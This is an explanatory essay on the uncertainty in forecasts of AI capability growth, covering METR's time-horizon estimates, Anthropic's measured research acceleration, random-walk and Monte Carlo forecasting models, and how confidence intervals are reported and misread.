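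The base period also began at about the time the whole field seems to have sped up, based on Ho and colleagues' test. If Anthropic shared in that speed-up, its 1.9× was a further acceleration. If it didn't, part of the 1.9× may be Anthropic catching up with the field.

Other errors could make the estimate too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's practical impact.

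The uncertainty matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that Anthropic stated in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97× from one indicator in the private version of that report. No test with so few models can distinguish 1.97× from 2×. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

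### One developer and the whole field

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

Both reports could be right. The companies use different benchmarks, started from different positions, and may benefit from AI to different degrees. A steady index is also weak evidence against a modest acceleration, since in the example with 12 models, a true ratio of 1.3× would produce a significant result only one time in five. Google DeepMind's account shifted a few weeks later. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said in an interview reported by The News International that AI's help in building its successors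 was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

Data from one developer can show that faster progress is possible, and internal records can help explain it, but neither can establish how fast the field is moving, because a company can speed up by catching up. Suppose the field's best models improve by 14 points a year, and a company that had been improving at the same rate, 7 points behind, catches up within a year. It gains 21 points that year, 1.5 times its earlier rate, while the field's frontier moves no faster than before. If the company then takes the lead and keeps gaining 21 points a year, the frontier accelerates too, even if no other developer changes speed.

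Bot Mutiny reports that the ratio fell from 1.9× to 1.4× when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Neither explanation would make 1.9× a good estimate for the industry.

Averaging the two companies' results would not give a precise estimate either, because two companies provide as little information as two model families. With ratios of 1× and 1.9×, the 95% interval for the average would run from below zero to more than 7×.

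## From an uncertain rate to a forecast

A forecast projects a rate of progress into the future, so an error in the rate grows with the forecast's reach. Suppose an analyst estimates that task length doubles every 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months:

| Reach | Growth if doubling takes 5.1 months | 4.3 months | 3.7 months | Fastest divided by slowest | Time needed to reach the central forecast |
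|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.1× | 6.9× | 9.5× | 1.85 | 10 to 14 months |
| 3 years | 133× | 331× | 849× | 6.4 | 31 to 43 months |

The uncertainty in the growth factor compounds, so the three-year ratio is the cube of the one-year ratio. Over the same three years, the uncertainty in the date only triples, from about 4 months to about 12. The same forecast can therefore seem vague when stated as a growth factor but fairly precise when stated as a date.

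An error in the estimate of today's task length shifts every forecast date by the same amount. If the estimate is twice the true length, each date is about four months too early. This matters more than the error in the rate for a one-year forecast, but less for a three-year one.

### Shocks that persist

The table assumes that the true rate never changes. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, dropped that assumption and tested the result on historical prices. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the following year starts from wherever the last one ended. Their forecast takes the average of the last m yearly changes and projects it forward from the latest value. If s is the standard deviation of the shocks, the variance of the forecast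 error τ years ahead is

s² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the τ new shocks that will occur before the forecast date, and it would remain even if the analyst knew the drift exactly. The second comes from estimating the drift from only m past changes, which gives the estimate a variance of s²/m. Projecting the drift over τ years multiplies its error by τ and its variance by τ². The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data, and the second is larger for longer forecasts.

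The analyst must also estimate s from the same m changes, so the errors follow a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This raises the expected squared error by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m is 5. When m is 3 the expected squared error is infinite, although a 95% interval still exists. The next table shows how far that interval extends each way, in multiples of s:

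| Past changes (m) | 1 year ahead | 3 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0 | 10.5 | 28 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 15 |
| 16 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 3.4 | 6.2 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. For each possible date in the past, they forecast later costs from the previous five changes in cost and compared the forecasts with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with τ much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected.

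The likely reason is that good years tended to follow good years. Allowing for this correlation made the predicted errors match the actual ones. Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the correlation to produce this match, so the agreement is partly a result of that choice, but a single value worked for forecasts almost any distance ahead. Longer histories also reduced the errors, up to the 16 past changes that they tested in detail.

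The test probably makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement over their whole record, and a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones those would be. AI also lies outside the range of improvement rates they studied. Their fastest-improving technology, DNA sequencing, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year, while task length has recently grown by a factor of seven or more a year. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks.

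The formula still shows how much uncertainty a forecast leaves out when it assumes a constant rate. Suppose an analyst has six half-yearly changes in task length, which typically differ from their average by half a doubling. For a forecast three years, or six half-years, ahead, the 95% interval extends 4.5 doublings each way, a factor of about 22. At 4.3 months per doubling, that is 19 months of progress in either direction, compared with about six months in the first table.

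A straight-line fit gives a narrower interval because it treats each deviation from the line as lasting only one observation. If shocks persist, that interval is too narrow. With 11 yearly observations from a random walk, the fit's standard error for the slope is typically almost four times too small. The fit's 95% prediction interval extends about 2.7s each way three years ahead and 3.7s ten years ahead, compared with 4.5s and 10s from the random-walk formula.

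AI data probably contain both lasting and temporary deviations from the trend. A better training method has a lasting effect because later models inherit it, while a lucky benchmark result does not. METR and Epoch AI mostly publish straight-line fits, so their intervals account for temporary deviations better than lasting ones.

### METR's date for one-month tasks

METR extrapolated its original trend to estimate when AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a version of its first study of task length, gives a central estimate of mid-2029 and an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

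For each source of error, METR changed the data at random 10,000 times and recalculated the date. It resampled the tasks, the attempts and the models, multiplied the times humans took by random factors, and varied choices such as how to weight similar tasks. Resampling the models accounts for a source of error that METR's usual interval for the doubling time leaves out, because METR calculates that interval with a fixed set of models.

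The interval covers two years because the data made a doubling time much longer than eight months unlikely. It leaves out future changes in the trend and the possibility that results on these tasks don't carry over to real work. METR said these two factors accounted for most of its uncertainty. Fitting only the models from 2024 and 2025 put about half the probability in late 2026 and 2027, outside the main interval, but that fit used just seven models.

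### A forecast for October 2028

Ho and colleagues extrapolated their capability score instead. They expected the best models to reach about 4.4 by October 2028, up from 2.65 for GPT-5, and converted this to a time horizon with a formula fitted to METR's data:

time horizon = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

They report a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula's output must be in minutes, since that gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours. A score of 4.4 then converts to about 1,900 hours. That is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours, and neither matches the reported 17 weeks.

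The ends of the forecast interval, 2.6 and 30 weeks, show that the team counted a week as 168 hours. With weeks of that length, they correspond to scores of 4.0 and 4.66. GPT-5's score would reach exactly those values after three years at 0.45 and 0.67 units a year, the ends of the interval for the trend. The central trend of 0.55 units a year would give a score of 4.3 and a horizon of about 8 weeks. The central forecast of 17 weeks requires a score of about 4.5, so it looks too high for the study's own formula.

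The forecast's "17 weeks" are 168-hour weeks, and METR's working month is 167 hours, so the forecast means about 17 months of human work. Reading it as four months would understate the forecast by a factor of four.

The interval includes the error in the yearly trend but not the error in the conversion formula, even though scores explain only 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon and the forecast lies far beyond the data. If the formula's coefficient were 10% lower and the line still passed through the same point at a score of 2, the horizon at a score of 4.4 would be shorter by a factor of 2.4.

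### When compute growth slows

Both forecasts assume that whatever drove past progress will continue. One alternative is to forecast the drivers themselves, but results for other technologies suggest this would improve accuracy only modestly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from cumulative production with forecasts from time alone. The forecasts from production were only slightly better, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction.

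For AI, the main driver to consider is compute, whose growth may slow as training becomes more expensive. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from a simple relationship:

growth of horizon = γ · (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

All three growth rates are in logarithms. The multiplier γ is about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The model also assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that need compute. Algorithmic progress therefore slows when compute growth slows, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

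Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and move the forecast date for AI completing one-month tasks from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is longer, at seven years, because the 80% horizon starts shorter and more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

The result would change if algorithms improved at their own pace regardless of compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a compute-efficiency gain of 3.5× a year, and their 95% interval converts to a range of 1.9× to 37×. If training compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year, halving its growth (in logarithms) would have these effects:

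| Compute-efficiency gain | Fall in horizon growth if algorithms depend entirely on compute | If algorithms don't depend on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9× a year | 50% | 35% |
| 3.5× a year | 50% | 27% |
| 37× a year | 50% | 15% |

The wide interval for the compute-efficiency gain therefore carries over directly to the forecast, unless the analyst assumes that algorithms depend entirely on compute. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed that human researchers also contribute to better algorithms, the effect of halving compute growth fell only from 50% to about 45%.

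The estimate of γ comes from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A straight line on logarithmic axes explains 95% of the variation in horizons within families, and a curve with diminishing returns explains 97%. Although the two fit almost equally well, the slowdown delays one-week tasks by seven years with the curve and by two with the line.

### Several shapes that fit the same data

In an early-2026 reanalysis, Moss found the same problem in METR's trend. Moss modelled AI ability over time with four shapes: a straight line (which means exponential growth in task length), two curves that steepen, and one that levels off. All four gave similar estimates for the past and predicted left-out results about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

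In one of Moss's examples, an automated coder needs to handle tasks that take a person 125 years. With equal weight on the two steepening curves, the average date for reaching that level was June 2030 or April 2031, depending on the definition of 80% success. The choice of curve shape can matter far more than that definition, because the curve that levels off almost never reached even one-month tasks.

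A short record can't settle the matter, because a slight bend is hard to see. Suppose the number of doublings since the middle of a three-year record is

2.8t + 0.1t²

where t is in years. The last term changes no horizon within the record by more than a quarter of a doubling, which is easily lost in the scatter of individual models. Five years after the record ends, it adds 4.2 doublings and makes the horizon 19 times as long. A downward bend of the same size would make it 19 times shorter.

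Instead of choosing one shape, an analyst can give each a probability and average the forecasts. The average should be over probabilities, since a shape that never reaches the milestone has no date to average. Here is an invented example:

| Shape | Weight | Reached by end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepening | 30% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Exponential | 50% | 40% | 90% | 100% |
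| Levelling off | 20% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Weighted average | | 48% | 77% | 83% |

The combined median falls in early 2029, but there is a 17% chance that AI has not reached the milestone by the end of 2035. An analyst who used only the exponential shape would give that outcome no chance. Moving half of the levelling-off shape's weight to the exponential shape would cut the 17% to about 8%.

The weights must come partly from judgement, because it is risky here to calculate them only from how well each shape predicts left-out data. The predictive scores in Moss's main analysis differ by up to about six points on a logarithmic scale. A six-point difference converted directly into weights would favour one shape over another by 400 to 1, even though Moss regards the fits as equally good.

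### Forecasts with many uncertain inputs

A Monte Carlo forecast extends this averaging to every uncertain input. Each run draws a value for each input and produces a date, and the distribution of these dates is the forecast. More runs make the forecast smoother but don't correct badly chosen input distributions.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses this method to predict when an automated coder will arrive, meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the original version, which extrapolated METR's time horizons and then adjusted for slower growth in compute and staff, AI's help with research, and the possibility that each doubling is easier than the last.

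METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the parameter for that last possibility, one of 33 in the AI Futures model, could alone move the date from 2028 to 2049.

In its second-quarter update of 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate how capable an automated coder must be. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simplified version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that uplift was 2× at the time, that an automated coder would require 20×, and that uplift minus one doubles every 5 months. It would then have to grow by a factor of (20 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 19, or 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and give a forecast of spring 2028.

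With the other inputs unchanged, a doubling time of 3.5 months would shorten the wait to 15 months, and a current uplift of 1.04×, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound, would lengthen it to almost four years.

The full model runs the three methods separately and combines their results using weights that each forecaster chooses. All three gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is fairly weak evidence, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

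The other two forecasters used their judgement to widen or delay the model's forecast. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. In the December 2025 version, Eli Lifland had moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. All these forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they exclude delays caused by regulation.

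### Inputs that move together

Many Monte Carlo models draw each input independently. If the inputs that delay a milestone tend to occur together, this makes the forecast too narrow. When n inputs have equal effects on the date and every pair has a correlation of r, the true spread is

√(1 + (n − 1)r)

times the spread from independent draws. With 8 inputs and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.5. With 33 inputs it is 2.7, so even weak correlations matter in a large model.

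METR's simpler model has eight parameters, mostly educated guesses, and draws them independently. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research is mid-2032. A date after 2036 would require both steeply diminishing returns to research and slow automation. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of both would be 1%. If a common cause, such as unexpectedly hard research problems, always produced both, that chance would be 10%.

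Drawing the effects of compute and algorithms independently can also make a forecast too wide. Past data determine their combined effect more precisely than either effect alone, but independent draws include cases where both are large, which would contradict the observed trend. One remedy is to take both values from the same bootstrap refit, so that an overestimate of one comes with an underestimate of the other.

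### Past forecasts and the outcomes in 2026

METR's original trend, with a doubling time of seven months, was too slow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. From there, the original trend would have predicted a horizon of about 4 hours by April 2026, and the faster trend from 2024, with a doubling time of about four months, would have predicted roughly 10 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, released that month, was at least 16 hours. The faster trend came closer, even though it was based on fewer models and METR had less confidence in it.

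One-month tasks are 3.4 doublings longer than 16-hour tasks. If task length kept doubling every four months, AI would reach one-month tasks around mid-2027, about a year before the start of the 80% interval. At the old rate of seven months per doubling, AI would reach them in spring 2028, still before that interval. But if the true horizon was only 8.5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, and growth slowed to the old rate, the date would be late 2028, inside the 80% interval.

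Ho and colleagues also tested their method on past data. A line fitted to capability scores up to September 2024 slightly underestimated scores over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived just after the cutoff. They chose that cutoff as a particularly hard test, so the small error is mildly encouraging for forecasts one year ahead, though it provides little evidence about forecasts three years ahead.

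The best-known detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, erred in the other direction. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025, and it described very rapid progress over the following years. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put actual progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace. The second-quarter update raised this to 70–90%, but it also removed some older predictions, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

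By April 2026, the *AI 2027 Tracker* on LessWrong had rated 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and four as behind. The other 22 were only emerging or not yet testable. The success rate is therefore 51% across all predictions, or 87% across those with a clear result.

The group's forecast dates have moved a lot. Its December 2025 model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model, mainly because of changes to the model rather than new data. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. New data should usually narrow such a forecast, but the AI Futures Project notes that signs of slower progress could widen it, because compute and staff are likely to grow more slowly in later years.

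These checks can't show whether the published intervals are wide enough. An 80% interval should miss the true value one time in five, so a single miss proves little. The 53 predictions in one scenario aren't independent tests, because a surprisingly fast year for AI makes most of them look too cautious at once. Farmer and Lafond could judge their intervals because they had thousands of forecasts from 53 separate technologies, but AI forecasters have only a few years of results from one technology.

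## How the intervals are reported and how they are read

On 19 December 2025 METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart of time horizons. The estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of the interval is 11 times the bottom, because few tasks in the suite were long enough for the model to fail them. Many readers paid attention only to the point estimate.

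### What readers made of the chart

By April 2026, investors were studying the chart for signs that the AI boom was speeding up or fading, and AI companies were competing for the highest score, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times feature in the Indian Express. The feature put the latest doubling time at three to four months, after a "sharp upward turn" with models like Opus 4.5.

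Some writers treated uncertain estimates as exact. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* says that AI in April 2026 could do tasks that take humans 17 hours, although METR warns on the chart itself that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The newsletter Natural 20 went further and treated the interval as evidence of ability. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, but the newsletter stressed that the interval reached 98 hours, or more than two work weeks. The upper limit was that high because METR had too few hard tasks, and it fell to 66 hours after METR corrected its fitting procedure.

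### METR's note of January 2026

Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original study, responded to such readings in a January 2026 METR note. Kwa wrote "we mean those error bars" about the Opus 4.5 interval, and admitted having no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because a set of tasks that happens to suit one model tends to suit others. Even so, Kwa saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous record.

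The note also corrects misreadings of the time horizon, which measures an amount of human work, not how long an AI can run unattended. People cannot necessarily hand over every task shorter than a model's horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

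Doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI can do. A more capable model may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes people longer to fix. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. They are similar for mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the AI must operate a computer by looking at the screen.

Kwa still stood by the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months, which the study had set out to measure.

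### Few tasks, many models

The critics' best argument is that each new record is based on very little data. METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range that the best models crossed during most of 2025. If a model passes half of 14 independent tasks, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from roughly 25% to 75%. The fitted curve also uses shorter and longer tasks, but these help only if the curve has the right shape. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the first estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

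The human times also rest on little data. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin counts about three successful timings per task in the main set, from people METR recruited largely through its staff's contacts. METR paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed, but Witkin argues that most still had a financial reason to work slowly.

METR's intervals treat the time humans need for each task as exact. When ErnestScribbler included the errors in these times, the intervals for the horizons widened by only 14%, because many of the errors cancel across the whole suite. Witkin expected the missing uncertainty to be enormous, and for single tasks it may be. The calculation can't correct for testers who were all slower than the specialists who would normally do the work.

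In the chart's defence, METR published the interval alongside the estimate, and the trend rests on many models whose horizons range from seconds to hours. A rough calculation shows how much this helps. It takes the change from an earlier model to Opus 4.5, treats the earlier model's horizon as exact, and uses the bottom, middle and top of the Opus 4.5 interval:

| Starting model | Doubling time if Opus 4.5 is at 1h 49m | At 4h 49m | At 20h 25m |
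|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (early 2019, about 2 seconds) | 6.9 months | 6.2 months | 5.3 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025, 56 minutes) | 9.4 months | 3.8 months | 2.0 months |

An elevenfold uncertainty in the estimate for the last model hardly affects a trend measured over almost seven years, but over nine months it means that progress could have been slower than the long-run trend or three times as fast. The defence therefore works for the long-run trend but not for the claim that Opus 4.5 showed an acceleration.

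That claim gained support in January, when METR (2026) re-estimated the model's horizon on an enlarged task suite at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval of 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. The same calculation from Claude 3.7 Sonnet now gives a doubling time of 2.5 to 6.0 months, shorter than the old trend of about seven months. But the lengths of most of the long tasks are only estimates, and in the note Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with the warning that a consistent error in them could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

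### Complaints about what the chart measures

Other critics would object to the chart even if its intervals were narrow. When Claude Mythos Preview set a record in May 2026, Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, called 50% success a low bar and asked for results at 95% or 99%. METR can't produce those results with its present data. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

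MIT Technology Review had earlier called the chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. Its November 2026 article on the updated version examined how far progress on work that a program can check carries over to work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar" at designing AI evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. None of the designs was useful yet. The article's explanation for the lag is that reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

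The same day, Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the charts may be right about benchmarks but are badly wrong about real work. Inside Google and OpenAI, the tasks that models completed 80% of the time were 41 and 33 times shorter, respectively, than extrapolations from METR's results implied. Naam notes that METR had expected some gap, since specialists can be up to ten times faster than its testers.

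A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling, it would put forecasts off by a year and a half if real work improved at the same pace. Naam's evidence that OpenAI's figure grew more slowly than the charts imply is the more serious challenge, though the evidence covers only June to October. METR's intervals don't account for either problem.

The complaints therefore need different remedies:

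| Complaint | Kind of problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Few long tasks | Statistical error | More long tasks |
| Few human timings | Statistical error | More timings per task |
| Testers slower than specialists | Biased measurement | Different testers |
| Solutions available online | Biased measurement | Private tasks |
| 50% success is too low | What is measured | A higher threshold and many more tasks |
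| Tidy, checkable software tasks | What is measured | Other kinds of work |

Witkin treats most of these as reasons to discard the chart. One reader replied that the chart clearly contains some information, and that critics should predict how far its results will carry over to other work. Naam's comparison is a step towards testing that.

### Do intervals cost trust?

Researchers may leave out an interval because they fear it will make them look unreliable. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested whether it does in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants read short texts containing a number, with or without a statement of its uncertainty. The experiments varied the topic, the size of the uncertainty, and whether the text expressed it in words or as a numerical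 range.

People noticed the uncertainty, and on average they trusted the numbers slightly less. Explicit verbal statements that a number was uncertain caused most of this drop, while ranges had little effect. Words like "estimated" or "about" did not make people see the number as more uncertain, so a writer who replaces an interval with "about" keeps readers' trust but does not convey the uncertainty.

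*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), however, cites a study of forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range than after seeing a single number. Average reactions can also hide disagreement among readers. The 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that 25–49% of participants saw ranges for environmental health risks as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. In focus groups on breast-cancer screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education, while women with more education wanted doctors to show it to patients.

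It is unclear how well these findings apply to AI, where the two ends of an interval can support opposite conclusions. The findings also mostly concern readers' trust rather than their understanding, and readers can trust an interval completely and still misread it, as the Natural 20 newsletter did with METR's.

### Choices in reporting a result

Units can change how large a difference looks. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it enlarged its task suite, which METR described as 20% more rapid progress. The doubling time was 20% shorter, but the number of doublings a year rose by 26%, and the yearly growth factor rose by 50%, from 4.6× to 6.9×. A report can avoid the ambiguity by giving both the doubling time, 131 days (107 to 161), and the yearly growth factor, 6.9× (4.8× to 10.6×).

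An interval should be reported with its confidence level, because a higher level gives a wider interval. If errors are normally distributed, a 95% interval is about 1.5 times as wide as an 80% one. METR uses 95% for doubling times but used 80% for its forecast of one-month tasks. Anson Ho's 80% interval for the compute-efficiency gain was 2× to 50×, with a best guess of 10×. If that uncertainty is normal on a logarithmic scale, the 95% interval is about 0.9× to 120×, which includes the possibility of no progress (1×). An 80% interval is enough for planning around likely outcomes, but a safety decision may depend on unlikely ones.

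A report should give the full interval where possible, and otherwise say what the analysis held fixed. Treating human times as exact made little difference to METR's intervals, but in the worked example with three Llama families, treating the compute slope as exact lowered the top of the interval from 3,400× to 20×.

If several methods are reasonable, reporting a separate result for each shows which choices matter. METR ran the original tasks on two software systems and got similar horizons for Opus 4.5, 289 and 270 minutes, but 122 and 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An interval from only one system would not have shown that the choice of system mattered more for Sonnet 4.5 than for Opus 4.5.

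A statistical interval and an overall judgement also need separate labels. METR gave two ranges for the acceleration at Anthropic: a confidence interval of 1.5× to 2.8× for the company's index, and a broader judgement of about 1.3× to 3×. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez summarises the judgement by saying that progress is about twice as fast on tasks that are easy to measure, and that the true figure could be "anywhere between" 1.3 and 3. This wording works well for a general audience, but "anywhere between" makes the range sound like a firm limit.

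A range across model families, such as 1× to 50×, should not carry a percentage. Listing the three estimates of 4×, 5× and 20× is more informative because it shows that two families roughly agree and one does not. A pooled interval instead estimates the average across all recipes. With three families that interval is 1.7× to 2,700×, so a report that includes it should explain that the upper limit mostly reflects the tiny sample.

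Sometimes the data do not determine the upper end of an interval. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR's interval was 8.5 to 55 hours, and the upper limit is well beyond METR's longest task. The lower limit is more useful. The bottom of a 95% interval, taken on its own, is a 97.5% lower limit, so one could report "at least 8.5 hours, with no reliable upper limit". Dropping the interval would make the central estimate look exact.

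Rounding matters for the same reason. Writing "4 hours 49 minutes" implies that the estimate is precise to the minute, but the data support nothing more precise than "about 5 hours (2 to 20)".

### Two versions of one finding

Here is a misleading summary of the December 2025 result for Opus 4.5:

> Claude Opus 4.5 can work on its own for 4 hours and 49 minutes, 67% longer than the previous record. AI's abilities now double every four months, so it will be able to do a full week's work within about a year.

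The arithmetic is correct, but the first sentence confuses human work with running time and presents an uncertain comparison as exact. The second extends a recent trend on software tasks to all work and gives no range for the date. An adequate version is longer:

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 has an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person who is new to the project about 5 hours. The 95% confidence interval is 2 to 20 hours. The interval accounts for the choice of tasks but treats the human completion times as exact, and its upper end is poorly determined because the suite has few long tasks. The tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers, so results on everyday work may be much worse. Task length has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth may have been faster recently, but this result alone is not enough to establish that.
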